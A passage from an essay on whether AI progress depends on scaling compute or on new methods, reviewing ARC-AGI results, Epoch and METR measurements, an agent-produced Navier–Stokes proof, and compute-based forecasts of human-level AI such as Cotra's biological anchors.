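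Language models have also begun to control robots. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. According to the announcement, the model controlled a simulated two-armed robot better than most systems designed specifically for robots, and it improved even on robot tasks for which Anthropic had never explicitly trained it. This weakens the case that a system built around language cannot learn to act in the physical world, but it does not address LeCun's complaint about how much experience such a system needs first.

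In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, Marcus recalls often warning that language models would stay unreliable and that more training data would not fix their weaknesses in factual accuracy, reasoning, unusual cases and generalisation. In March 2026 he claimed support from an unlikely source, Sam Altman. *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* quotes Altman as betting that researchers can still find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time.

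Altman conceded less than the headline suggests. He proposed using AI to help find a better design, but a better design may exist even if the present one has not reached its limit. Marcus also points out that scaling has not led to AGI. That was true in March on most definitions, but it was also true in 2020, and larger models gained new abilities over the next several years.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker asked whether bigger is always better. In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Hooker also plotted two years of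 submissions to a public leaderboard and found that compact models consistently beat much larger ones.

Hooker credits techniques that add little training compute for gains in capability: training models to follow instructions, having them reason step by step, letting them look up documents, and training small models on the outputs of larger ones. She notes that scaling laws predict loss far more reliably than they predict results on practical tasks.

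Her comparisons show that methods matter, but parameters are a poor measure of compute. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 7 × 10²³ operations for Llama and about 4 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Llama had 4% of Falcon's parameters but used nearly a fifth as much training compute. Training a small model on a large one's outputs also requires building the large one first.

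Several of these critics now run companies. Hooker runs Adaption Labs, which Fortune (2026) describes as a significant bet against the industry's belief in scaling. She wants models that learn continuously, without expensive retraining, and calls this probably the most important problem she has worked on. Leaving large laboratories shows how strongly the founders hold their views, but it is not evidence that language models will fail. Transformer notes that language models might reach AGI before any alternative is ready. The large companies can also adopt rival ideas. At the start of 2025, for example, Google DeepMind announced work on models that simulate the world.

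### AlexNet and the transformer

Supporters of the weak version argue from history, and they often begin with AlexNet. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered this neural network in a contest to identify the contents of photographs. Its error rate was about 40% lower than the best conventional rival's, and within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks. Krizhevsky had trained it in his bedroom in less than a week, using two gaming graphics cards.

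The first transformer needed almost as little compute. In 2017 a team at Google trained the larger version of the model on eight chips for three and a half days, using about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, and it translated better than earlier systems. GPT-4 probably took more than a million times as much compute. Sutskever told Patel that none of the original transformer experiments used more than 64 chips, equivalent to perhaps two of today's. He argues that a researcher needs some compute to prove an idea, but not the largest amount available.

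Both cases also partly support the view that capability comes from more computing power. LeCun had built neural networks of the same general type as AlexNet more than 20 years earlier, to read handwritten digits. Krizhevsky's team made the network much larger, trained it on more than a million labelled photographs and ran it on two graphics cards, which made the extra computation affordable. Nobody could have bought the equivalent of those cards in 1990, though they look cheap today. A supporter of compute can therefore treat LeCun's digit reader as the demonstration and AlexNet as the scaling. Sutskever says that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but could manage only tiny demonstrations, which convinced nobody.

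Google's team showed that the transformer, then a new design, was good at translation, but not that it could learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. That ability became useful only when OpenAI built GPT-3. The history supports the claim that new methods often start small, but it gives much less support to the claim that new capabilities do.

Sometimes a system that uses a lot of computing power shows a capability first, and systems that use less follow. The small models that outperform Falcon and BLOOM in Hooker's examples mostly do what large language models could already do, somewhat better and with less computing power. Patel made a related objection to Sutskever, that the transformer became the standard design only as researchers confirmed that it worked at larger and larger sizes, and Sutskever accepted it.

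### The ARC-AGI record

If present methods cannot produce some human ability, models should keep failing a good test of it as they grow. The computer scientist François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests around problems new to the system, so that it cannot succeed by recalling its training. In ARC-AGI-2, a system is shown a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

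When Chollet and colleagues described the test in a May 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3, then a leading reasoning model, scored 3%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 95% and Claude Fable 5.1 90%, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8%, according to results from ARC Prize, which runs the tests, cited in thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

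Small teams improved almost as fast. ARC Prize also holds a competition for programs that can run offline, without calling a company's model over the internet. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, and credits symbolic reasoning and programs that adapt to each puzzle while solving it. This is good evidence that better methods can greatly improve performance, although the teams could build on models that others had trained at great expense. The largest companies' models had already passed 90% by the time of the results, so here too the more expensive systems reached that level first.

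In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a harder test made up of small interactive games. Players get no instructions and have to discover both the goal and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%.

The scores measure efficiency as well as success. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. The person is the second best of ten first-time players. An AI that finishes a level in as many actions as the person, or fewer, scores 100%. One that needs twice as many scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. A model that finished every level but needed about a fifth more actions than the person would score 70%.

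The table shows the scores through 2026. "Standard" means ARC Prize's own setup, and "adapted" means a setup with features suited to a particular company's models.

| Month | Model | Standard | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the highest score reported at launch | 0.37% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
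| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The July figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the standard score for September, and Fortune (2026) gives the adapted score. thezvi reports both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and the one score for Fable 5.2.

The same model can score very differently in the two setups. In July the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action, so the model had to start its reasoning again every time. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material when it ran out of room, and the score rose fivefold with no further training. Chollet objects to setups that contain knowledge about the test, but he accepts general features that any customer can use. A developer who saw only the 7.8% score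 could have mistaken a lack of memory between moves for a lack of intelligence. This is a practical reason to distrust claims that models lack an ability altogether.

Knowledge built into a setup can also make a model look more capable than it is. The Decoder describes a trial in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with software that people had written for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who wrote the software had solved the first game, and their solution did not carry over to the second.

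Within eight months, new results showed that the scores of March 2026 had not proved language models incapable of exploring an unfamiliar world. Marcus's expectation that these systems would keep struggling with reasoning and unusual cases also looks much weaker, especially after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

But we can't conclude from the scores that extra compute was responsible. The November models differ from the March models in more than size, and developers rarely disclose everything they changed. McCandlish said that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which suggests that larger training runs were not the main cause, at least at that company. To find out, a developer could train a much larger model using an early 2026 recipe and test it on ARC-AGI-3. If its score stayed near zero while models with newer recipes passed 70%, the critics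 would have strong evidence that new methods were necessary.

LeCun could therefore accept every figure in the table. He denied that developers would succeed "just by scaling", and he can credit each advance to whatever else they changed. But if every improvement to a language model counts as a new method, the strong version adds little to the weak one, and few supporters of compute would disagree with it. A critic who wants to make a forecast that could fail has to say in advance which changes would count as new. Language models pretrained on text and then improved with RL have already gone well beyond what many critics expected.

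### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI tried a test much closer to employment, judging models by the standards it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why ordinary benchmarks may overstate a model's usefulness: test designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, they often compare models with earlier AI instead of with people, and developers sometimes train for the test. In the October round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

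The October leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on Epoch's grading scheme. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) put Fable 5.2 at about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 65%, even though the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

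Sutskever's over-practised student would have much the same weaknesses. thezvi similarly describes GPT-6.2 Astra as a model that solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 evidently do not guarantee good judgement about ordinary research.

Epoch's results support the strong version less than they first appear to. That version depends on there being an ability that models lack altogether, but a model that earns 82% of the available marks can already do much of what the tasks require. The leading score also rose by 17 points in a month. Because the employee standard is a pass mark, a model can improve a great deal and still fail every task. In February, Epoch's Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and the AI he tested also failed all of his tasks, but Hong and colleagues report that he expected this to change by the end of the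 decade.

The remaining gaps are also becoming harder to identify. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer, and says Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He still finds important areas where it falls well behind people, but he no longer attributes them to simple errors or invented facts. This makes the demonstration-first view harder to act on, because researchers cannot easily look for a way to produce an ability that nobody can specify.

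Learning is probably the clearest candidate for a missing ability. ARC-AGI-3 tests part of it by making players learn each game from scratch, and the best models now need about as few actions as a capable person. But these models have trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and their parameters do not change as they play. Sutskever points out that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of that data, yet would not make some of the mistakes that models make. He also thinks people depend on continual learning, picking up a job by doing it, and Hooker founded her company to build models that can do the same. A model that kept improving at an unfamiliar job for months, from modest amounts of its own experience, would be the kind of demonstration they have in mind.

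## What "scaling" can mean for an intelligent system

A developer with a new data centre can train a larger model, give a model more reinforcement learning, let it think for longer, run more copies of it at once, run more research experiments, or serve more users. People call all six "scaling", but they have different effects and limits.

| What the developer does | What increases | What stays fixed | What the developer measures | Where it stops helping |
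|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining run | Parameters and training text | The recipe | Loss on unseen text | Each tenfold increase lowers loss by less, and good text runs out |
| More RL | Practice attempts at scored tasks | The pretrained model that RL starts from | Success rate on tasks | The model never succeeds, or the grader rewards bad work |
| Longer thinking | Reasoning on each problem | The trained model | Success rate per attempt | The model lacks knowledge it needs, or keeps repeating a mistake |
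| More parallel copies | Attempts or agents per problem | The trained model | Share of problems that at least one copy solves | No copy has a realistic chance, nothing can check the answers, or each step depends on the last |
| More research experiments | Trial runs of new recipes | The models already in use | How quickly better recipes appear | Experiments must wait for one another, or small trials mislead |
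| More users served | Requests handled | The trained model | Work done, or revenue | Demand runs out |

Pretraining and RL change the model's parameters, so it can do things in one attempt that it could not do before. Longer thinking does not change the parameters, but it can let the same model solve harder problems. Research experiments do not improve any existing model, but they may lead to a better way to build the next one.

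Serving more users produces more work of the same standard. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* distinguishes this from doing harder work. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task repeated 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. METR considers a task long only if people can't easily divide it up, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault.

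People who use "scaling" in different senses can disagree about plain facts. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it focused on expanding the later stages of training for a smaller model. An observer could say that OpenAI had scaled down if they meant pretraining, or scaled up if they meant reinforcement learning.

### Many attempts at one problem

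Running more copies is harder to classify, because it can make a very unreliable ability dependable or achieve nothing at all. Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.001, the model fails 999 times in 1,000 on average, but the probability of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 0.99995. The table compares this problem with one the model is 100 times less likely to solve on each attempt and one it cannot solve.

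| Attempts | p = 0.001 | p = 0.00001 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% | 0% |

A test usually contains problems of both kinds. If half its problems had p = 0.001 and half had p = 0.00001, 10,000 attempts at each would solve about 55% of them, and solving nearly all the rest would take 100 times as many attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in small language models attempting 128 maths problems. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially as attempts increased, as the formula predicts. Average success across the set improved much more slowly, because a few problems had extremely low values of p.

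Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set of competitive programming problems. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of them with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Eight models from another family, Pythia, solved none, possibly because their training included less computer code. This result fits the view that a capability must be demonstrated before it can be scaled. But a model with a 0.03% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail 10,000 times in a row about 5% of the time, so 10,000 failures are not enough to tell whether an ability is missing or very weak.

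p is rarely exactly zero, because a model that gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability will write any correct answer if sampled enough times. In practice, an ability counts as missing when p is too small for the model to be likely to succeed in any feasible number of attempts.

Extra copies also mostly produce more answers to search through if nothing can check which are correct. In the same experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of a set of maths problems when given 100 attempts at each, and to 98.44% when given 10,000. The researchers then picked one answer per problem without knowing which were right, either by taking the most common answer or by having another model score them. Over the same range, their best method improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

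Automatic checks make repeated attempts much more useful. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts, because the software came with tests that a correct repair had to pass. The best single-attempt result by any system at the time was 43%.

Copies can also work together, but then they spend part of their effort on communication. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, giving each the same tools and total compute. On financial analysis, where members could take separate parts, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step limited the next, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. Adding agents also tended to lower the score when a single agent already succeeded more than 45%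 of the time.

The teams had no more compute than the single agents, so the experiment measured how much performance was lost by dividing up work. More compute might make up for that loss. Still, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which adding agents eventually stopped helping or made results worse, because the agents duplicated one another's work, reasoned too similarly or put too much effort into coordination.

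### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions could develop a singularity, a point at which its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that a singularity can form when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

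OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company produced its proof. On 1 September, it set groups of agents to work on several open problems. The agents used an unreleased model that OpenAI considered significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

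If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, a single agent would have needed about 100 years to work the same number of hours. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

This is good evidence that a large team of agents can solve an extremely hard problem quickly, but it does not show how much the number of agents mattered. The formula assumes independent attempts, whereas these agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's staff also assigned different versions of the problem to different groups, collected the most useful ideas and passed them on. Partway through, they switched to a further-trained version of the model. To isolate the effect of the number of agents, OpenAI would have had to give the same model,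 ideas and guidance to far fewer agents.

The agents also built on earlier work by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had worked out how to combine an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one with a singularity. By 2023 they had used this method to produce a singularity in a version of the Euler equations, but the outside force in their solution was not smooth enough to meet the conditions of the prize. Someone who thinks methods come first can credit Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the demonstration, though someone who emphasises compute can reply that the agents completed the missing step.

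Credit for that step is disputed. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had solved several closely related problems with help from AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI admits that rumours of their work prompted its own effort. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to the pair's unpublished work and benefited from it. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of that work before its release, and says the proofs differ significantly. It thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

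In Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, Buckmaster says Bubeck offered to let him write the paper announcing the full result, but without Alpöge as a co-author. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the affair raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

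### Is intelligence a quantity?

Altman's rule that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources assumes that intelligence is a quantity. Whether this assumption makes sense depends on what kind of scale can measure intelligence.

An ordinal scale gives only an order, such as the places in a race, which show who finished ahead of whom but not by how much. An interval scale also has equal steps, so the rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, and the apparent doubling disappears. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful. Length, time and the number of operations in a training run are all measured on ratio scales.

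A researcher needs only an ordinal scale to say that one model is more capable than another. They need an interval scale to say that progress has slowed, or that every tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain, and a ratio scale to say that one model is twice as intelligent as another.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability is a true interval scale. He compares the problem to judging footballers by running speed, which is easy to measure and helps a player, but a footballer who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. Similarly, equal falls in loss do not necessarily mean equal gains in intelligence.

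### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most benchmarks are useful for only a short time, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models that have taken different tests. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the formula

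score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

- C is the capability of the model.
- D is the difficulty of the benchmark.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve.
- σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

A model scores 50% when its capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best match all the known scores. This method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams.

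Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. As a model's capability goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

The formula depends on the gap between capability (C) and difficulty (D), so adding 100 to every C and D doesn't change its results. Doubling every C and D while halving every slope doesn't change them either. The test results therefore cannot determine where zero lies or how large a unit is. Epoch AI chose a convenient scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

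This is why "twice as intelligent" has no meaning on the ECI. GPT-5's ECI score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The 2025 paper set zero at the difficulty of an older benchmark called WinoGrande. On that scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and 1.97, so GPT-5's score was 35% to 46% higher. The percentages differ mostly because the zero moved, and neither measures how much more intelligent GPT-5 is.

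On a single benchmark, "twice" can have the narrower meaning of twice the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The formula implies that each extra ECI point multiplies those odds by a fixed amount. The number of points needed to double them varies by benchmark, from about 3.3 on ARC-AGI to 8.7 on WeirdML.

The size of the steps is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that, in theory, a rise of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis objects that this follows from assuming the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark. If the curves can differ, the scores only rank the models. He also points out that researchers design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the rate of progress.

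Ho and colleagues' results are close to Altman's rule. They expected capability to rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, as long as the training recipe stayed the same, and estimated the slope from three families of Llama models. Ten times the compute added about 0.39 units of capability on average, with a range of about 0.28 to 0.46 across families. The average is a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. These results give Altman's rule a unit of capability, but the straight line still depends on the assumed curve.

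A single score also doesn't show how a model's abilities differ. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model, but their formula predicted scores fairly well on benchmarks with enough data. The index is therefore a reasonable guide to which models are generally stronger.

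### Measuring capability in hours

METR's time horizon uses a unit with a true zero. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, or estimates how long they would take, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. METR (2026) used about 230 tasks and fitted each model's results with the formula

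chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the ECI's, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. But METR bases its scale on how long people take, so it does not have to choose an arbitrary zero.

Doubling a model's time horizon from two hours to four does not make the model twice as capable, or able to take over twice as much work. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) points out that a model with a longer horizon may need help less often but fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes a person longer to fix.

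METR's time horizons also apply only to the kind of task it tests, mostly self-contained work in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involved using a computer by sight, and Kwa put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that the longer tasks in METR's original study averaged 3.2 out of 16 on METR's messiness scale. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

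The measurements are also imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The later Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. The added successes made the fitted curve steeper, so it reached 50% success at a shorter task length. METR now considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

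Lewis uses Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to show why hours cannot be units of capability. If they were, the gain of about seven hours between the two models would be larger than all the progress before it. Measured in doublings, that gain is only about 1.3, compared with about 13 from GPT-2's two-second time horizon to Opus 4.5's.

The choice of scale also affects whether progress looks steady or explosive. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. A steady rise of 15 points a year on the ECI would therefore look like an eightfold annual rise in the time horizon. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes progress in 2024 and 2025 as about tenfold a year, which is fair for time horizons but does not mean that models became ten times as intelligent.

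### Skill and the ability to learn

Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, thinks that measures of skill alone don't capture intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows, how much experience it gets and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. ARC Prize uses this definition and warns that developers can use unlimited training data or built-in knowledge to raise a system's skill without making it more intelligent. Suppose two chess programs start with the same knowledge and end up playing equally well, but one needs 1,000 practice games and the other needs 10 million. By Chollet's definition, the program that needs fewer games is more intelligent.

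By this definition, a larger training run can add a lot of skill without making a system more intelligent. Running more copies of the model or serving more users doesn't make it more intelligent either, because it learns nothing from them.

But a larger model may also learn more from each piece of text. Under Hoffmann's formula, a model with ten times as many parameters as Chinchilla would reach the same loss with about 30% to 40% as much text, depending on the version of the constants. Training it would take roughly three to four times the compute, so the developer would be using computing power to make up for a shortage of text. This applies only to predicting the same kind of text, and a model that does it well may still be slow to learn an unfamiliar job.

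*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions Chollet's definition. It agrees that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of this. A system that already knew how to do almost every job would be enormously useful even if it learned slowly.

Efficiency is also hard to measure. ARC-AGI-3 squares the ratio of human actions to model actions, so a model that scores twice as high is not twice as efficient. The benchmark counts actions only from the start of the game, so it leaves out what the model and the person learned beforehand.

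## Forecasts that express human-level AI as an amount of compute

A forecaster can avoid measuring intelligence by estimating how many operations it would take to produce a machine that does what people do. If budgets and chip prices follow steady trends, the forecaster can then work out when a developer will be able to afford that many operations.

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which Cotra wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. Cotra pictured TAI, or transformative AI, as a single model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did once many copies were running. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, and then when a developer could pay for it.

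### The biological anchors

The human brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra based her estimates, which she called anchors, on what it took to produce a brain. Her central figure for the brain's speed was 10¹⁵ operations a second.

The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation one brain performs while growing up. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 32 years, or about a billion seconds. Cotra raised this estimate about a thousandfold, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.

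The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Most animals have been tiny, so Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode worm performing 10⁴ operations a second, with 10²¹ such animals alive at any time. Over a billion years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ operations.

Her other anchors assume a neural network somewhat larger than a brain and estimate how much training it would need:

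training compute = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process what a person handles in one second. Cotra's central value was 10¹⁶.
- H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. It may be one second for predicting the next word and months for running a project.
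- P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴.
- K and α are constants that convert parameters into the number of training examples needed. With α at about 0.8, the model needs roughly 10¹³ examples.

With a horizon of 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁴ × 10¹³ = 3 × 10³³ operations. Cotra used a range of values for each quantity, and her median for horizons of this kind was about ten times higher. The table shows the medians from Epoch AI's summary of her report, with the probability she gave each anchor.

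| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median operations | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation up to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
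| Evolution | All nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | | 10% |

The medians span 13 powers of ten, and Cotra considered the horizon her greatest uncertainty. She also ruled out amounts of compute below about 10²³ operations, which is what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, and she reduced the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷. If AlphaStar's compute were enough for transformative AI, she reasoned, some company would probably have built it already.

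### When spending crosses the line

Cotra expected better methods to halve the compute required every two to three years. She also expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years. She capped that spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Together these assumptions gave an 8% chance that a developer could afford the training run by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median year was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

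In the forum post *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that many of her numbers were still in flux. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* kept her estimates of the compute required, but replaced her inputs for chip prices, spending and efficiency with predictions from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. This changed the model's results substantially.

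### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a forecast published in 2023, estimates how much compute it would take to train a model whose writing people could hardly distinguish from an expert's. It doesn't rely on comparisons with the brain.

Suppose a judge has to decide whether a person or a model wrote a text. If a person wrote it, each token provides evidence equal, on average, to the model's avoidable loss, which is the gap between its loss and the floor in Hoffmann's formula. A judge who wants odds of nine to one needs about 2.2 units of evidence, the natural logarithm of 9. Chinchilla's avoidable loss was about 0.25, so a perfect judge could recognise its writing after about nine tokens.

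Epoch AI's staff guessed that people need to read about 53 times as many tokens as a perfect judge to identify a language model's text, and called this perhaps the most subjective number in their forecasting model. They then set a target, based on the length of a scientific paper, for how much a person would have to read before identifying the language model. Their 80% range was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of about 21,000. At the midpoint, a perfect judge would need about 400 tokens, so the avoidable loss would have to fall to about 0.0055.

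Extending the Chinchilla example until the loss falls that far takes about 10³⁵ operations with Hoffmann's published constants and about 10³² with the corrected ones. The correction lowers this estimate by a factor of about 1,000, even though it changed Chinchilla's predicted loss by only 0.03. Training with even 10³² operations would require around 40 times as much text as Villalobos and colleagues estimated was available.

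Epoch AI describes the result as a soft upper bound, because someone may find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human writing almost perfectly. Its forecast therefore moves each estimate two-sevenths of the way, on a logarithmic scale, towards 10²⁵, the size of the largest training run at the time. An estimate of 10³⁵ becomes about 10³².

After adding trends in spending, chips and methods, Epoch AI got a median date of 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. It presented this as a well-informed extrapolation, not as its researchers' overall view.

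### Davidson and effective compute

Effective compute counts better methods as extra operations, so a forecaster can keep the threshold for human-level AI at its 2020 value and estimate when effective compute will reach it.

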